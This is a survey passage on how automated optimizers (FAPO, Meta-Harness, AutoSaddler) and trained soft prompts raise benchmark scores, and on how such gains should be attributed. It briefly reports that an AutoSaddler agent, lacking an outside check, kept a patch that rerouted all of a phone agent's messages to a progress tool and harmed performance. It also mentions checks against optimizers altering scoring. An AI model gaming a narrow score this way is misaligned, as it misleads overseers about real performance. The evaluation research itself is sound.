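*FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to optimize pipelines. It can change the prompt text, settings such as the number of documents to retrieve, and the structure of the pipeline. It starts with the prompts and changes the settings or structure only if the prompts stop improving and the evidence points to a different cause. To find that cause, FAPO records the output of every step, and a separate agent groups the failures by the step where they began and judges whether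 a prompt could fix them. Another agent checks each proposed change for leaked answers and for attempts to alter the scoring.

On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, FAPO's analysis found 13 answers that were nearly right but too wordy, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. An instruction to be brief raised exact match on the validation set from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. Much of the gain therefore came from putting answers in a form that the metric accepts. FAPO then attributed most of the remaining failures to retrieval.

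Across six benchmarks and three target models, FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of 18 comparisons, and its average lead over all 18 was 14.1 points. In 12 of the 18, FAPO changed only prompts and led by about four points on average. In the other six, it also changed the pipeline's structure and led by an average of 33.8 points.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) sets fewer limits. Its proposer, also Claude Code, can rewrite the whole scaffold, including how it builds prompts, what it retrieves and what it stores in memory. The proposer can search a folder containing the code, scores and full traces of all earlier candidates. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal.

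No separate procedure identifies the cause of a failure. In one run, the first two candidates each combined a code fix with a new prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent suspected the prompt, tested the code fixes without it, and later moved to a safer change, which became the best candidate of the run. Access to the traces seems important. On text classification, the best candidate scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the agent could read the traces, compared with 41.3% when it saw only code and scores. Adding summaries of the traces to the code and scores did not help, with a best score of 38.7%.

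The chosen scaffold reached 48.6% on the test questions for that task with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The best hand-designed scaffold reached 40.9% and used over four times as much added text. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.4% with the new scaffold and 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-built one. That lead is weak evidence because it amounts to one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89. *HERO* (2026), which uses Meta-Harness for comparison, keeps the initial scaffold unless a candidate beats it.

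*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returned to a more structured search. It can edit the scaffold's prompts, its tools, and the code that controls the agent as it runs, such as code that adds a reminder before a certain tool call. It cannot change the benchmark or the scoring code. An agent reads the failed traces alongside the scaffold's code, considers several possible causes and writes a patch. The patched scaffold then runs on the same small batch of tasks and, if it does better, on a development set. Another agent notes which tasks the patch fixed and which it broke, and these notes guide later patches.

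The tests used Claude Opus 4.6 and drew the training, development and test tasks from different groups, such as different software projects. Each optimizer ran once, and its chosen scaffold ran three times on the test tasks:

| Benchmark | Original scaffold (%) | GEPA (%) | Meta-Harness (%) | AutoSaddler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (tasks on a simulated phone) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
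| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 37.3 | 42.5 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

Meta-Harness had much more freedom than GEPA but did no better overall. Park and colleagues had to adapt both methods to some of these benchmarks, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to four of 40 test tasks. A second AutoSaddler run on GAIA2 reached 58.6%, so luck in the search can change the result by several points.

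Further GAIA2 tests help explain the difference. When a single model call diagnosed the failures, the score fell from 62.0% to 57.8%. Without the fixed list of patch types, it fell to 56.9%, and 91.5% of the patches only changed text. An agent that is free to edit everything apparently still tends to reword prompts, although new tools and changes to the control code passed the batch test more often.

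Removing the development set and the notes on each patch lowered the score the most, to 50.6%, below that of the original scaffold. In that run, the agent added a tool for progress updates and then redirected all the phone agent's messages to it. The patch was kept because there was no check outside the training tasks that could reveal the harm. The share of previously solved development tasks that now failed rose from 8% to 22%. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) tries to find such problems earlier by choosing which training tasks to run next, either to recheck known weaknesses or to look for new ones.

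### How much of the score belongs to the model

When only the prompt changes, the model still produces the whole answer. Once the search can add code, tools or documents, some of the work moves out of the model, and so does some of the credit. The evaluator can split the gain into two parts. Let $S(p, c)$ be the score with prompts $p$ and scaffold $c$. The search starts from $p_0$ and $c_0$ and ends at $p_1$ and $c_1$, and $p'$ is the best set of prompts for the original scaffold. Then

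$$S(p_1,c_1) - S(p_0,c_0) = \underbrace{S(p',c_0) - S(p_0,c_0)}_{\text{prompts alone}} + \underbrace{S(p_1,c_1) - S(p',c_0)}_{\text{changing the scaffold too}}$$

The results from Kassianik and colleagues allow a rough version of this split on two benchmarks, with GEPA's prompts standing in for $p'$:

| Benchmark and model | Original pipeline (%) | GEPA, prompts only (%) | FAPO, structure too (%) |
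|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer, GPT-4.1 Mini | 43.9 | 59.7 | 84.4 |
| HoVer, GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3 | 31.8 | 80.3 |
| HoVer, Gemma 3 12B | 24.9 | 54.0 | 86.7 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.7 | 54.8 | 93.7 |
| IFBench, GPT-5.4 Mini | 24.5 | 48.4 | 86.1 |
| IFBench, Gemma 3 12B | 34.7 | 42.5 | 62.3 |

On IFBench, FAPO added ordinary code that edits the answer until it meets the constraints. For example, the code can correct the format when the model ignores the one requested. GPT-4.1 Mini's 93.7% therefore measures how well the whole pipeline meets the constraints, not whether the model has learned to follow instructions. The 54.8% is a better guide to the model's own ability to follow them.

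On HoVer, FAPO added one or two further rounds of retrieval, with several queries in each. With GEPA's prompts, the three models were up to 28 points apart. With FAPO's retrieval code, they were within about six points of each other, and the smallest model had the highest average. Ranking the models by these later scores would mainly measure the retrieval code. The averages are also unstable, with standard deviations of up to 17 points on HoVer and 29 on IFBench. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this to some runs finding a structural change while others changed only prompts.

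Comparing an optimized tool with a simple version of it can show how much the optimization contributed. Lee and colleagues had Meta-Harness design a way to retrieve worked solutions from a library of over 500,000 solved math problems. On 200 olympiad-level problems, five models averaged 34.1% without the library, 37.5% with a standard keyword search of it, and 38.8% with Meta-Harness's method. About 3.4 of the 4.7 points gained came from having the library and a basic way to search it.

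Knowledge can also enter through the proposer. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) points out that Meta-Harness relies on an outside frontier model to build another model's scaffold. If Claude Opus 4.6 writes a rule for classifying legal cases into a weaker model's scaffold, a higher score may reflect Opus's legal knowledge. This is easier to check in code than in weights, since an evaluator can read the code and look for hard-coded answers or facts.

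Which score to report depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A risk estimate should include the tools and code that outsiders could add. For a comparison between models, every model needs the same scaffold and a similar number of calls. Either score is easier to interpret if the evaluator also reports the result with optimized prompts alone and lists everything the search added.

Even a gain attributed to prompts alone may come partly from model settings, such as the token limit. In the FAPO tests, GPT-5.4 Mini initially scored below the older GPT-4.1 Mini on four of six benchmarks. Its 16,000-token limit covered both hidden reasoning and the answer, and many of its answers were too short or malformed for the grading program to read. The optimization logs show that it became competitive only with a limit of 24,000 to 28,000 tokens and a higher reasoning setting.

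## Soft prompts trained by gradient descent

The optimizers described so far search over text or code. An evaluator who has the model's weights can instead train a soft prompt, which consists of input vectors rather than words.

### How training works

A language model first replaces each token of its input with a vector, which it looks up in a table. All later steps work on vectors, so the model can also process vectors that are not in the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used this to develop a method called prompt tuning:

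1. The optimizer places $k$ free vectors in front of the vectors for the task. They can start as random numbers or as copies of the vectors for real words.
2. The frozen model processes the whole sequence and assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer.
3. The optimizer computes the loss, which is low when these probabilities are high. It then uses backpropagation to find how the loss would change with each number in the free vectors.
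4. It moves those numbers a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing else changes.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with further batches of training tasks.

The objective is

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P \in \mathbb{R}^{k\times d}} \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta\big(y \mid [P;\,E(x)]\big)$$

Here $P$ is the soft prompt, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, $E(x)$ is the task $x$ after the table lookup, and $y$ is the correct answer. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so training adjusts only $k \times d$ numbers. For example, 20 vectors of width 4,096 contain 81,920 numbers, and a model with 8 billion weights has about 100,000 times as many.

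In the train example, the training answers are bare numbers such as "30". After enough steps, the vectors would make the model likely to reply with only a number of minutes, although the prompt contains no written instruction to do this.

Lester and colleagues tested the method with T5, a family of Google models, on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They trained 100 vectors for each task. Soft prompts matched fine-tuning the whole model with the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, but did worse with smaller versions. The largest model also got strong results from a single vector, while most sizes needed more than one to do well. The researchers used the same questions to decide when to stop training and to report results, so the soft-prompt scores are probably slightly high.

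With a soft prompt, T5 Large also outperformed GPT-3, a model over 220 times larger that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. This comparison is weak evidence of the models' abilities, because the soft prompt was trained on the full training set.

### Prefix tuning and AutoPrompt

A soft prompt enters the model at the first layer, and the model computes the vectors at those positions in every later layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) instead trained the vectors at those positions in all layers. With GPT-2, this matched fine-tuning at turning data tables into text while training only 0.1% as many parameters as the model has. With BART, a prefix of the same relative size scored lower than fine-tuning on news summaries (35.05 versus 37.25 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries).

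Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, because the model represents each token as a vector. Every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, which holds the values the model would compute at the prompt's positions. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that this equivalence depends on which way the model attends. In most current language models, each position attends only to earlier ones, so the values at the prompt's positions are the same for every task. In a model that attends in both directions, those values depend on the task, so no fixed prefix can reproduce them.

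*AutoPrompt* (2020) also uses gradients, but its prompts consist of real tokens. It starts with placeholders and replaces them one at a time. For each position, it ranks every token $w$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ and keeps the best $k$ as candidates:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\;\big[\, e_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \,\big]$$

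Here $e_w$ is the vector for token $w$, and the gradient measures how the probability of the correct answer responds to small changes in the current vector at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank the whole vocabulary. The ranking is only an estimate, because swapping one token for another is a large change, so the optimizer still has to test the candidates.

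The resulting prompts are usually unreadable strings of tokens, but anyone can type them into a model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases.

### Counting vectors as a measure of distance

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposed training soft prompts of different lengths to find how many vectors a behaviour requires. A behaviour that needs one vector is easily accessible, and one that needs hundreds is distant. If no number is enough, the behaviour may not be reachable through the model's input. Nordby preferred soft prompts to prefixes and fine-tuning because the latter two change the model's internal computation directly and might add abilities.

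The first version of the measure needs a target loss $T$. For a model $M$ and a set of tasks $D$, the conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that reaches the target:

$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\, n \in \mathbb{N} \;:\; L(M,D,n) \le T \,\}$$

where $L(M,D,n)$ is the loss after training $n$ vectors. Many tasks have no natural target, so the second version, conditional saturation, looks for the point at which more vectors stop helping. The paper prints its condition as $L(M,D,n+1) - L(M,D,n) \le \epsilon$, with the subtraction reversed. Whenever another vector lowers the loss, the left side is negative and the condition holds trivially. The intended definition is

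$$S(M,D) = \min\{\, n \in \mathbb{N} \;:\; L(M,D,n) - L(M,D,n+1) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

This is the smallest number of vectors after which one more lowers the loss by no more than $\epsilon$.

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of small open models. The table gives the losses for the smallest, with 70 million weights:

| Vectors | Ordinary text | Repeating one token | Repeating nine tokens | Pathfinding | Chess |
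|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.41 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 3.43 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 0.761 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 3.42 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 0.678 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.638 | 1.11 |

In the repetition task, the model had to repeat a fixed string over and over. For a one-token string, a loss of 19.1 means the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about five in a billion. One vector raised this probability to 16%, and four raised it to 99.96%. For a nine-token string, it took 64 vectors to bring the loss close to zero.

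Nordby expected no gain on ordinary text, because pretraining had already optimized the models to predict it, and found none. A clear gain could have meant that a model was predicting text worse than it could.

In a further test, the model had to predict the token eight places ahead. With 64 vectors, the loss of the 70M model fell from 27.8 to 9.75. Most of this drop came from the model no longer being confidently wrong, since treating all of the roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely would give a loss of about 10.8.

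In the pathfinding task, the model received an 8×8 grid with obstacles and had to write the moves from A to B. A small network generated the vectors from two conditions, the number of wasted moves and the number of invalid moves, so the evaluator could request a better or worse path. The 410M model reached its lowest loss, 0.544, with 16 vectors. In the published samples, it produced one perfect route but wrongly called another grid unsolvable. With one vector, the 70M model wrote correctly formatted moves that had little to do with the grid.

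In the chess test, the loss kept falling for much longer than in the other tests. The 70M model levelled off at about 0.99 with 512 vectors, and the 160M model reached 0.91 with 1,024 but still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concluded that the models probably had little chess ability and that the vectors had mainly improved surface features such as the format of the moves.

**Reverting fine-tuning.** This test used a soft prompt to try to make a version of TinyLlama fine-tuned for chat predict ordinary text as well as the original model, which has 1.1 billion weights. Without a soft prompt, the chat version's loss was 2.334 and the original's was 2.310. When each had a soft prompt of 64 vectors, the losses were 2.294 and 2.285, so the gap shrank by about two-thirds. This is only modest evidence that a soft prompt can undo fine-tuning, because the gap was small to begin with and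 the chat version still drifted into dialogue more often than the original.

The chat model's results also show a weakness in the definition of saturation. Its loss rose to 2.354 with one vector but fell to 2.307 with four. The formula would stop at zero vectors and miss the improvement at four.

The counts also depend on how well the training went. Nordby ran everything on one consumer graphics card and stopped most runs before the loss had levelled off. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) got the 160M Pythia model to reproduce passages of up to 80 tokens from a single vector in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. In the repetition test, the same model needed 64 vectors for nine tokens. The tasks differ, since the repetition had to start after arbitrary text and continue indefinitely, but the contrast suggests that many of the 64 vectors made up for limited training.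 A count from such a test is therefore an upper bound on the distance.

Comparisons between model sizes are also difficult. With one vector, the 410M model did better than the 70M model on repetition, but its vectors are twice as wide and can hold more information. In the chess test, each vector had its own small network to account for the players' ratings. With 1,024 vectors for the 160M model, these networks had about 100 million trained parameters, which gave them a lot of capacity to learn from the training games.

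### What a prefix cannot change

If soft prompts only reveal abilities, a high score with a soft prompt shows that the model already had the ability. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives the main theoretical argument that soft prompts add no new abilities. The argument concerns attention, the step in which each position in the text draws information from other positions.

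Suppose that position $i$ gives a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention to position $j$ of the task, and that its output is $t_i$. Adding a prefix with one vector $s$ takes away a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention. The new values are

$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = \alpha_i W_V s + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix of weights. If a position gives 60% of its attention to the departure time and 40% to the arrival time, a prefix that takes half leaves 30% and 20%. The ratio is still three to two. The prefix can only dilute the existing pattern and push the output towards the fixed direction $W_V s$. Fine-tuning can change the pattern itself. The same limit applies to soft prompts and worded prompts, since both are special cases of prefixes.

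Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers trained from scratch to process lists of numbers:

| Tasks in pretraining | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | Sort descending | 0 |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Each of the four | 90–98 |
| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93 |
| The same four | Replace each number with how often it occurs | 1 |

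The model could learn both tasks when its weights were changed. Fine-tuning all the weights reached 85% on descending order. On the counting task, LoRA, which makes small structured changes to the weights, reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%. The prefixes could select a skill from pretraining or combine two of them, but they failed when the task needed a new one.

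*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar limit in a different way. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor that starts with many hypotheses about its task and uses the prompt to narrow them down. On this view, a prompt can make the model behave as if it knew the task, provided that pretraining covered that task.

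In one study, researchers trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. A soft prompt of six trained vectors was enough to make the networks predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but the best sequence of six real flips was not. When the coin's bias could be either 20% or 80%, fine-tuning gave optimal predictions but no soft prompt did, even with 25 vectors. More evidence normally makes the predictor settle on one bias, whereas this task required it to keep exactly two possibilities open.

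These results come from small networks on artificial tasks, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits they found apply to large models. Their equations also describe only a single layer. A prefix that changes the first layer's output also changes the second layer's input, so it can change attention patterns there, though less freely than fine-tuning can.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed attention considerably in large language models, and that longer prefixes changed it more. The prefixes still performed badly, which the paper attributes to something other than fixed attention. This is compatible with the equations, which allow a prefix to take attention away from the task and to affect later layers, but it makes the equations weaker evidence of what a deep model can or cannot learn.

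### What trained vectors can add

A prefix can supply information even if it cannot create a new skill. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer that produces any desired output from one suitable vector, which serves as a lookup table. They thought that real pretrained models do not work this way. Experiments from 2025 show that pretrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters can also read out text stored in a vector.

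Kuratov and colleagues trained one vector for each text so that a frozen model would reproduce it. With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy, predicting each token from the vector and the correct preceding text. The maximum length was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release as for old books that may have been in its training data. For random words, where knowledge of language hardly helps, the maximum was still 792 tokens.

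They estimate that the vector supplied over 4,500 bits of information. That is clearly enough room for the answer key to 1,000 four-option questions, which takes up only 2,000 bits. A key is harder to use than a passage, though, because the model has to find the right entry for each question.

A test of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, shows how this can mislead an evaluator. Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used questions about invented writers. They trained a separate soft prompt for each question to make the model give the expected answer, and counted the vectors it took. For Llama 2 7B, the averages were:

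- 2.95 vectors for a model fine-tuned on the facts about the writers
- 3.06 to 3.40 for models that had then unlearned them by one of seven methods
- 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen them

None of the differences was statistically significant. Ten vectors could also produce random strings of over 400 characters. An evaluator who saw only the unlearned models might have concluded that they retained the knowledge, when in fact the vectors contained the answers.

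The number of vectors needed also depends on the length of training, which matters when using that number as a measure of distance. These counts came from attempts of up to 3,000 training steps each. With up to 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested on the same answer. An ordinary evaluation avoids this by testing on unseen tasks, where memorised training answers don't help, but a soft prompt can still learn regularities that the training and test sets share. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found this in tests of factual knowledge where the training and test facts did not overlap. For example, if most people in the training set were born in London, the vectors can make the model favour "London" whenever a question asks for a birthplace. The score on unseen people then rises even if the model knows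 nothing about them.

Some prefixes are meant to add knowledge. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) trains a prefix on questions about a set of documents until the frozen model answers as if the documents were in its context. The prefix is 10 to 100 times shorter than the text it replaces. *Cartridges* (2025), which introduced the method, found that prefixes worked better for this than LoRA, the reverse of the result for counting numbers. Prefixes thus seem well suited to adding facts but not procedures.

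Even the limit on procedures has exceptions. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights and no pretraining. With six vectors, it predicted coin flips almost optimally, even when it had to estimate an unknown bias from earlier flips, so the random network already contained computations that a soft prompt could use. The random network's predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in training, whereas the pretrained networks with soft prompts for a single coin stayed accurate up to 200.

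### Separating elicitation from teaching

One control is to train the same kind of soft prompt on a model with random weights. Any score it reaches there cannot come from pretraining. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) did this with GPT-2 on language-analysis tasks. With random weights, the prefix scored barely higher than always giving the most common answer, so the much higher scores with the pretrained model depended on what GPT-2 had learned. However, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of tests for factual knowledge, cites studies in which optimized prompts retrieved facts even from models with random weights.

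A random model cannot show everything that the vectors add, because it may be unable to use them. For example, a prefix that stores documents relies on the pretrained model's knowledge of language. A second control varies the amount of training data. If ten examples give nearly the same score on unseen tasks as 10,000, the model probably already had the ability, and the vectors only had to indicate which task to do. If the score keeps rising with more data, that suggests the vectors are storing information from the training data.

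*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) turns this idea into a measurement for fine-tuning by estimating how many bits of generally useful information training takes from the data. The paper uses toy models to develop the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching an absent one. It predicts, subject to testing, that elicitation needs few bits relative to the improvement, with each further example adding less, and that teaching needs many. For soft prompts, such a measure would have an advantage over counting vectors, because one vector can hold anything from a hint to a long passage of text.

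### Practical limits

Training a soft prompt requires the model's weights, so customers of a commercial service normally cannot do it. They also cannot insert a soft prompt in place of text. Nordby counts this as a safety advantage, because a soft prompt that brings out a dangerous behaviour is useless to someone who can only type text.

The loss also has to change smoothly with the vectors. The probability of a known answer does, but the share of unit tests that a program passes and the outcome of a long task with tools do not. For tasks scored in these ways, the evaluator usually has to train on examples of good answers. This makes the method least convenient for testing abilities beyond those of the people writing the test, and the examples may teach the model part of what the test is supposed to measure.

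Results are sensitive to training settings. Li and Liang found that training a prefix directly was unstable, so they had a larger network generate it during training and discarded the network afterwards. The prompt's starting values made a large difference to the smaller T5 models but hardly any to the largest. In the tests with random strings, some runs succeeded only after being restarted from a different random starting point.

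Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. That inference is safe only if the evaluator has tried several starting points and learning rates, and has shown that the same procedure works on a comparable task the model is known to be capable of.

### Reading soft prompts and moving them to other models

A natural way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the nearest word. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the words found this way can be meaningless or misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks and added a second term to the loss:

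$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(P, P_{\text{text}})$$

The first term measures errors on the task. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the vectors close to those of a chosen text. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On sentiment classification of film reviews, accuracy averaged 91.9% with the second term and 92.4% without it. With the second term, the words nearest to the vectors matched the chosen text almost perfectly, so a soft prompt that classifies reviews can read like an instruction to do something else. The effect was stronger in larger models. An evaluator therefore cannot check a soft prompt for leaked answers or harmful instructions by reading its nearest words.

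Soft prompts are also tied to the model they were trained on. A vector of width 4,096 does not fit into a model with embeddings of width 5,120. Even if the widths match, two separately trained models generally use different coordinates, so the same vector represents different things in each. Converting the vectors to words before transferring them is unreliable for the reason just given. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether an extra training constraint could produce soft prompts that work across models.

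An evaluator comparing models has to train a new soft prompt for each one, whereas a worded prompt can at least be tried on another model. One model can therefore score higher because its training run went better. Using the same data and number of vectors for every model does not fully solve this, since the best learning rate may differ and wider vectors have more trainable parameters. A fairer comparison gives each model the same tuning budget and reports the spread over several runs.

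## Gains over fixed and hand-written prompts

The size of an optimizer's gain depends on the prompt it is compared with. Studies use three baselines that are easy to confuse. A minimal instruction states the task in a sentence. A chain-of-thought prompt also asks the model to reason, which takes a few extra words and no search. An expert prompt is one a skilled person has tested on examples and revised.

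A gain over a minimal instruction shows that the prompt matters, but a person might have achieved the same gain by editing the prompt for a minute. A gain over a chain-of-thought prompt shows that the search found something beyond the best-known prompting technique. Only a gain over an expert's prompt shows that the search can replace skilled work.

In one case study by Lemos and colleagues, the gain from optimization depended heavily on which prompt it was measured against. GPT-4o mini had to judge whether a piece of data-analysis code was faulty. With a basic instruction, it was right 37.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After MIPROv2 rewrote the instruction, accuracy rose to 74.0%, a gain of 37 points. The researchers' own detailed prompt, which described three kinds of mistake and asked for reasoning, scored 64.0% without optimization, so the optimized instruction beat it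 by only 10 points. The best result, 82.0%, came from adding automatically chosen examples to the detailed prompt.

### What optimizers add to chain of thought

The Stanford study by Aali and colleagues measures the first two baselines separately. It ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five prompts. The first was HELM's standard prompt, the second put the same instruction into DSPy's plain template, and the third added a request for reasoning. Two optimizers, MIPROv2 and random search over bootstrapped demonstrations, produced the others.

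| Prompt | Mean of six models (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | o3 Mini (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) | Added prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM standard | 60.5 | 64.8 | 70.9 | 47.8 | 0 |
| DSPy template | 61.4 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 49.3 | 138 |
| Template with chain of thought | 66.2 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 59.0 | 164 |
| Random search | 66.5 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 60.3 | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 1,816 |

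The two optimizers together averaged 66.3%, 5.8 points above the standard prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt alone gained 5.7 points. The search therefore added about 0.1 points on average over chain of thought, and its prompts needed roughly 11 times as many extra tokens. Each optimization run cost less than $10, so the longer prompt may cost more than the search if the model answers many questions.

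A further test on MedCalc-Bench supports this reading. Aali and colleagues removed the reasoning request from the optimized prompts but kept the instructions and demonstrations unchanged. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% with the three prompts without the request and 21.7% with the three that included it. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without the request and 26.8% with it.

o3 Mini gained the least, 2.3 points at best, and its highest average came from the plain template. Since it reasons anyway, a request for reasoning adds little, and most of its gain seems to come from the layout of the prompt. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it went from 57.6% with HELM's prompt to 66.6% with the same instruction in DSPy's template. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 12.6 points.

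The best prompts changed the model ranking on five of the seven benchmarks, most clearly on GSM8K, where GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. GPT-4o reached that score with the chain-of-thought prompt, so no search was necessary. Other changes are too small to mean much. For example, Qwen3 4B passed Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times larger, on three benchmarks, but by at most 1.1 points. Better prompts can also widen the gap between models. On GPQA, the gap between o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

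An average near zero can also hide losses. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with the chain-of-thought prompt but 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt, eight points below even the standard prompt. MIPROv2's search had only 35 validation questions. Aali and colleagues tried GEPA on the same benchmark, where it averaged 69.6% over the six models, compared with 65.2% for the standard prompt and 72.3% for chain of thought. GEPA scored 5.6 points above chain of thought on GPT-4o but 11 points below it on Qwen3 4B.

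The exception is IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the plain template, 75.3% with chain of thought, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2. GEPA and MIPROv2 both improved on chain of thought by more than three points, though Aali and colleagues tested only this one model.

Each optimizer was run once per model and benchmark, with a single random seed. The confidence intervals account for the sampling of test questions but not for randomness in the search, so a second run could noticeably change any single score. The average is more reliable because it combines 42 model-benchmark pairs. Most of the benchmarks use multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and results might differ on tasks that require long written answers.

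### Eight models on chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (October 2026) tested newer models than the Stanford study. The model receives a position as text, with a list of legal moves, and has to name the best move. A puzzle takes one to five moves and counts as solved only if the model gets all of them right. The researchers used 559 puzzles for training and another 559 for testing. They ran six optimizers, including GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA, three times on each of eight target models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model, was the proposer.

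All searches started from the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers kept it minimal to see what each optimizer could produce from it. They state that they did not test whether optimization beats the best manual prompts.

| Target model | Seed prompt (%) | Best optimizer (%) | Change (points) | Significant gain with any optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
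| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | +0.1 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | +2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | +2.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | +0.7 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | +1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | +7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 (seed prompt kept) | 0 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | +0.8 | No |

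The largest gain, 7.57 points, amounts to about 42 more puzzles solved, while DeepSeek's gain amounts to about ten. The researchers ran 43 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and 14 were significant. Chance alone would produce about two, so optimization clearly helped in some cases, although one or two of the small gains may be luck. The table also slightly favours the optimizers, because it shows the best of six by test score.

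None of the six optimizers raised GPT-5.6 Luna's mean accuracy. Two returned the seed prompt in all three runs, and the other four lowered accuracy. Plain bootstrapping lowered it the most, from 31.7% to 23.2%.

Luna and Muse Spark reasoned at length with the seed prompt, writing about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move, and neither gained significantly. The four models that did gain gave almost no reasoning. Three of them used about 15 tokens per move, and the fourth, Jev, is a classifier that picks from the list of legal moves. This matches the result for o3 Mini. But short answers don't guarantee a gain, since GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also answered in about 12 tokens and hardly improved.

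The comparison did not include a hand-written chain-of-thought prompt, so we can't tell how much of Flash Lite's gain would have come from simply asking it to reason. Its best prompts were short, averaging 930 characters, of which 78% were examples and the rest chess advice. They moved Flash Lite ahead of Luna and Muse Spark, which cost about ten times as much per call with the seed prompt. A larger model would have helped far more, since Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% with the seed prompt and a higher reasoning setting.

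### Working prompts and ready-made examples

Developers rarely start from a single-sentence prompt. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) used seed prompts closer to those in real products. Their GSM8K prompt already asked the model to work step by step, and their prompt for turning questions into database queries contained five worked examples. They tested five unnamed models from 2024 on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They used TextGrad to rewrite the instructions for all eight datasets, and also used MIPRO on the public ones to optimize instructions and examples together.

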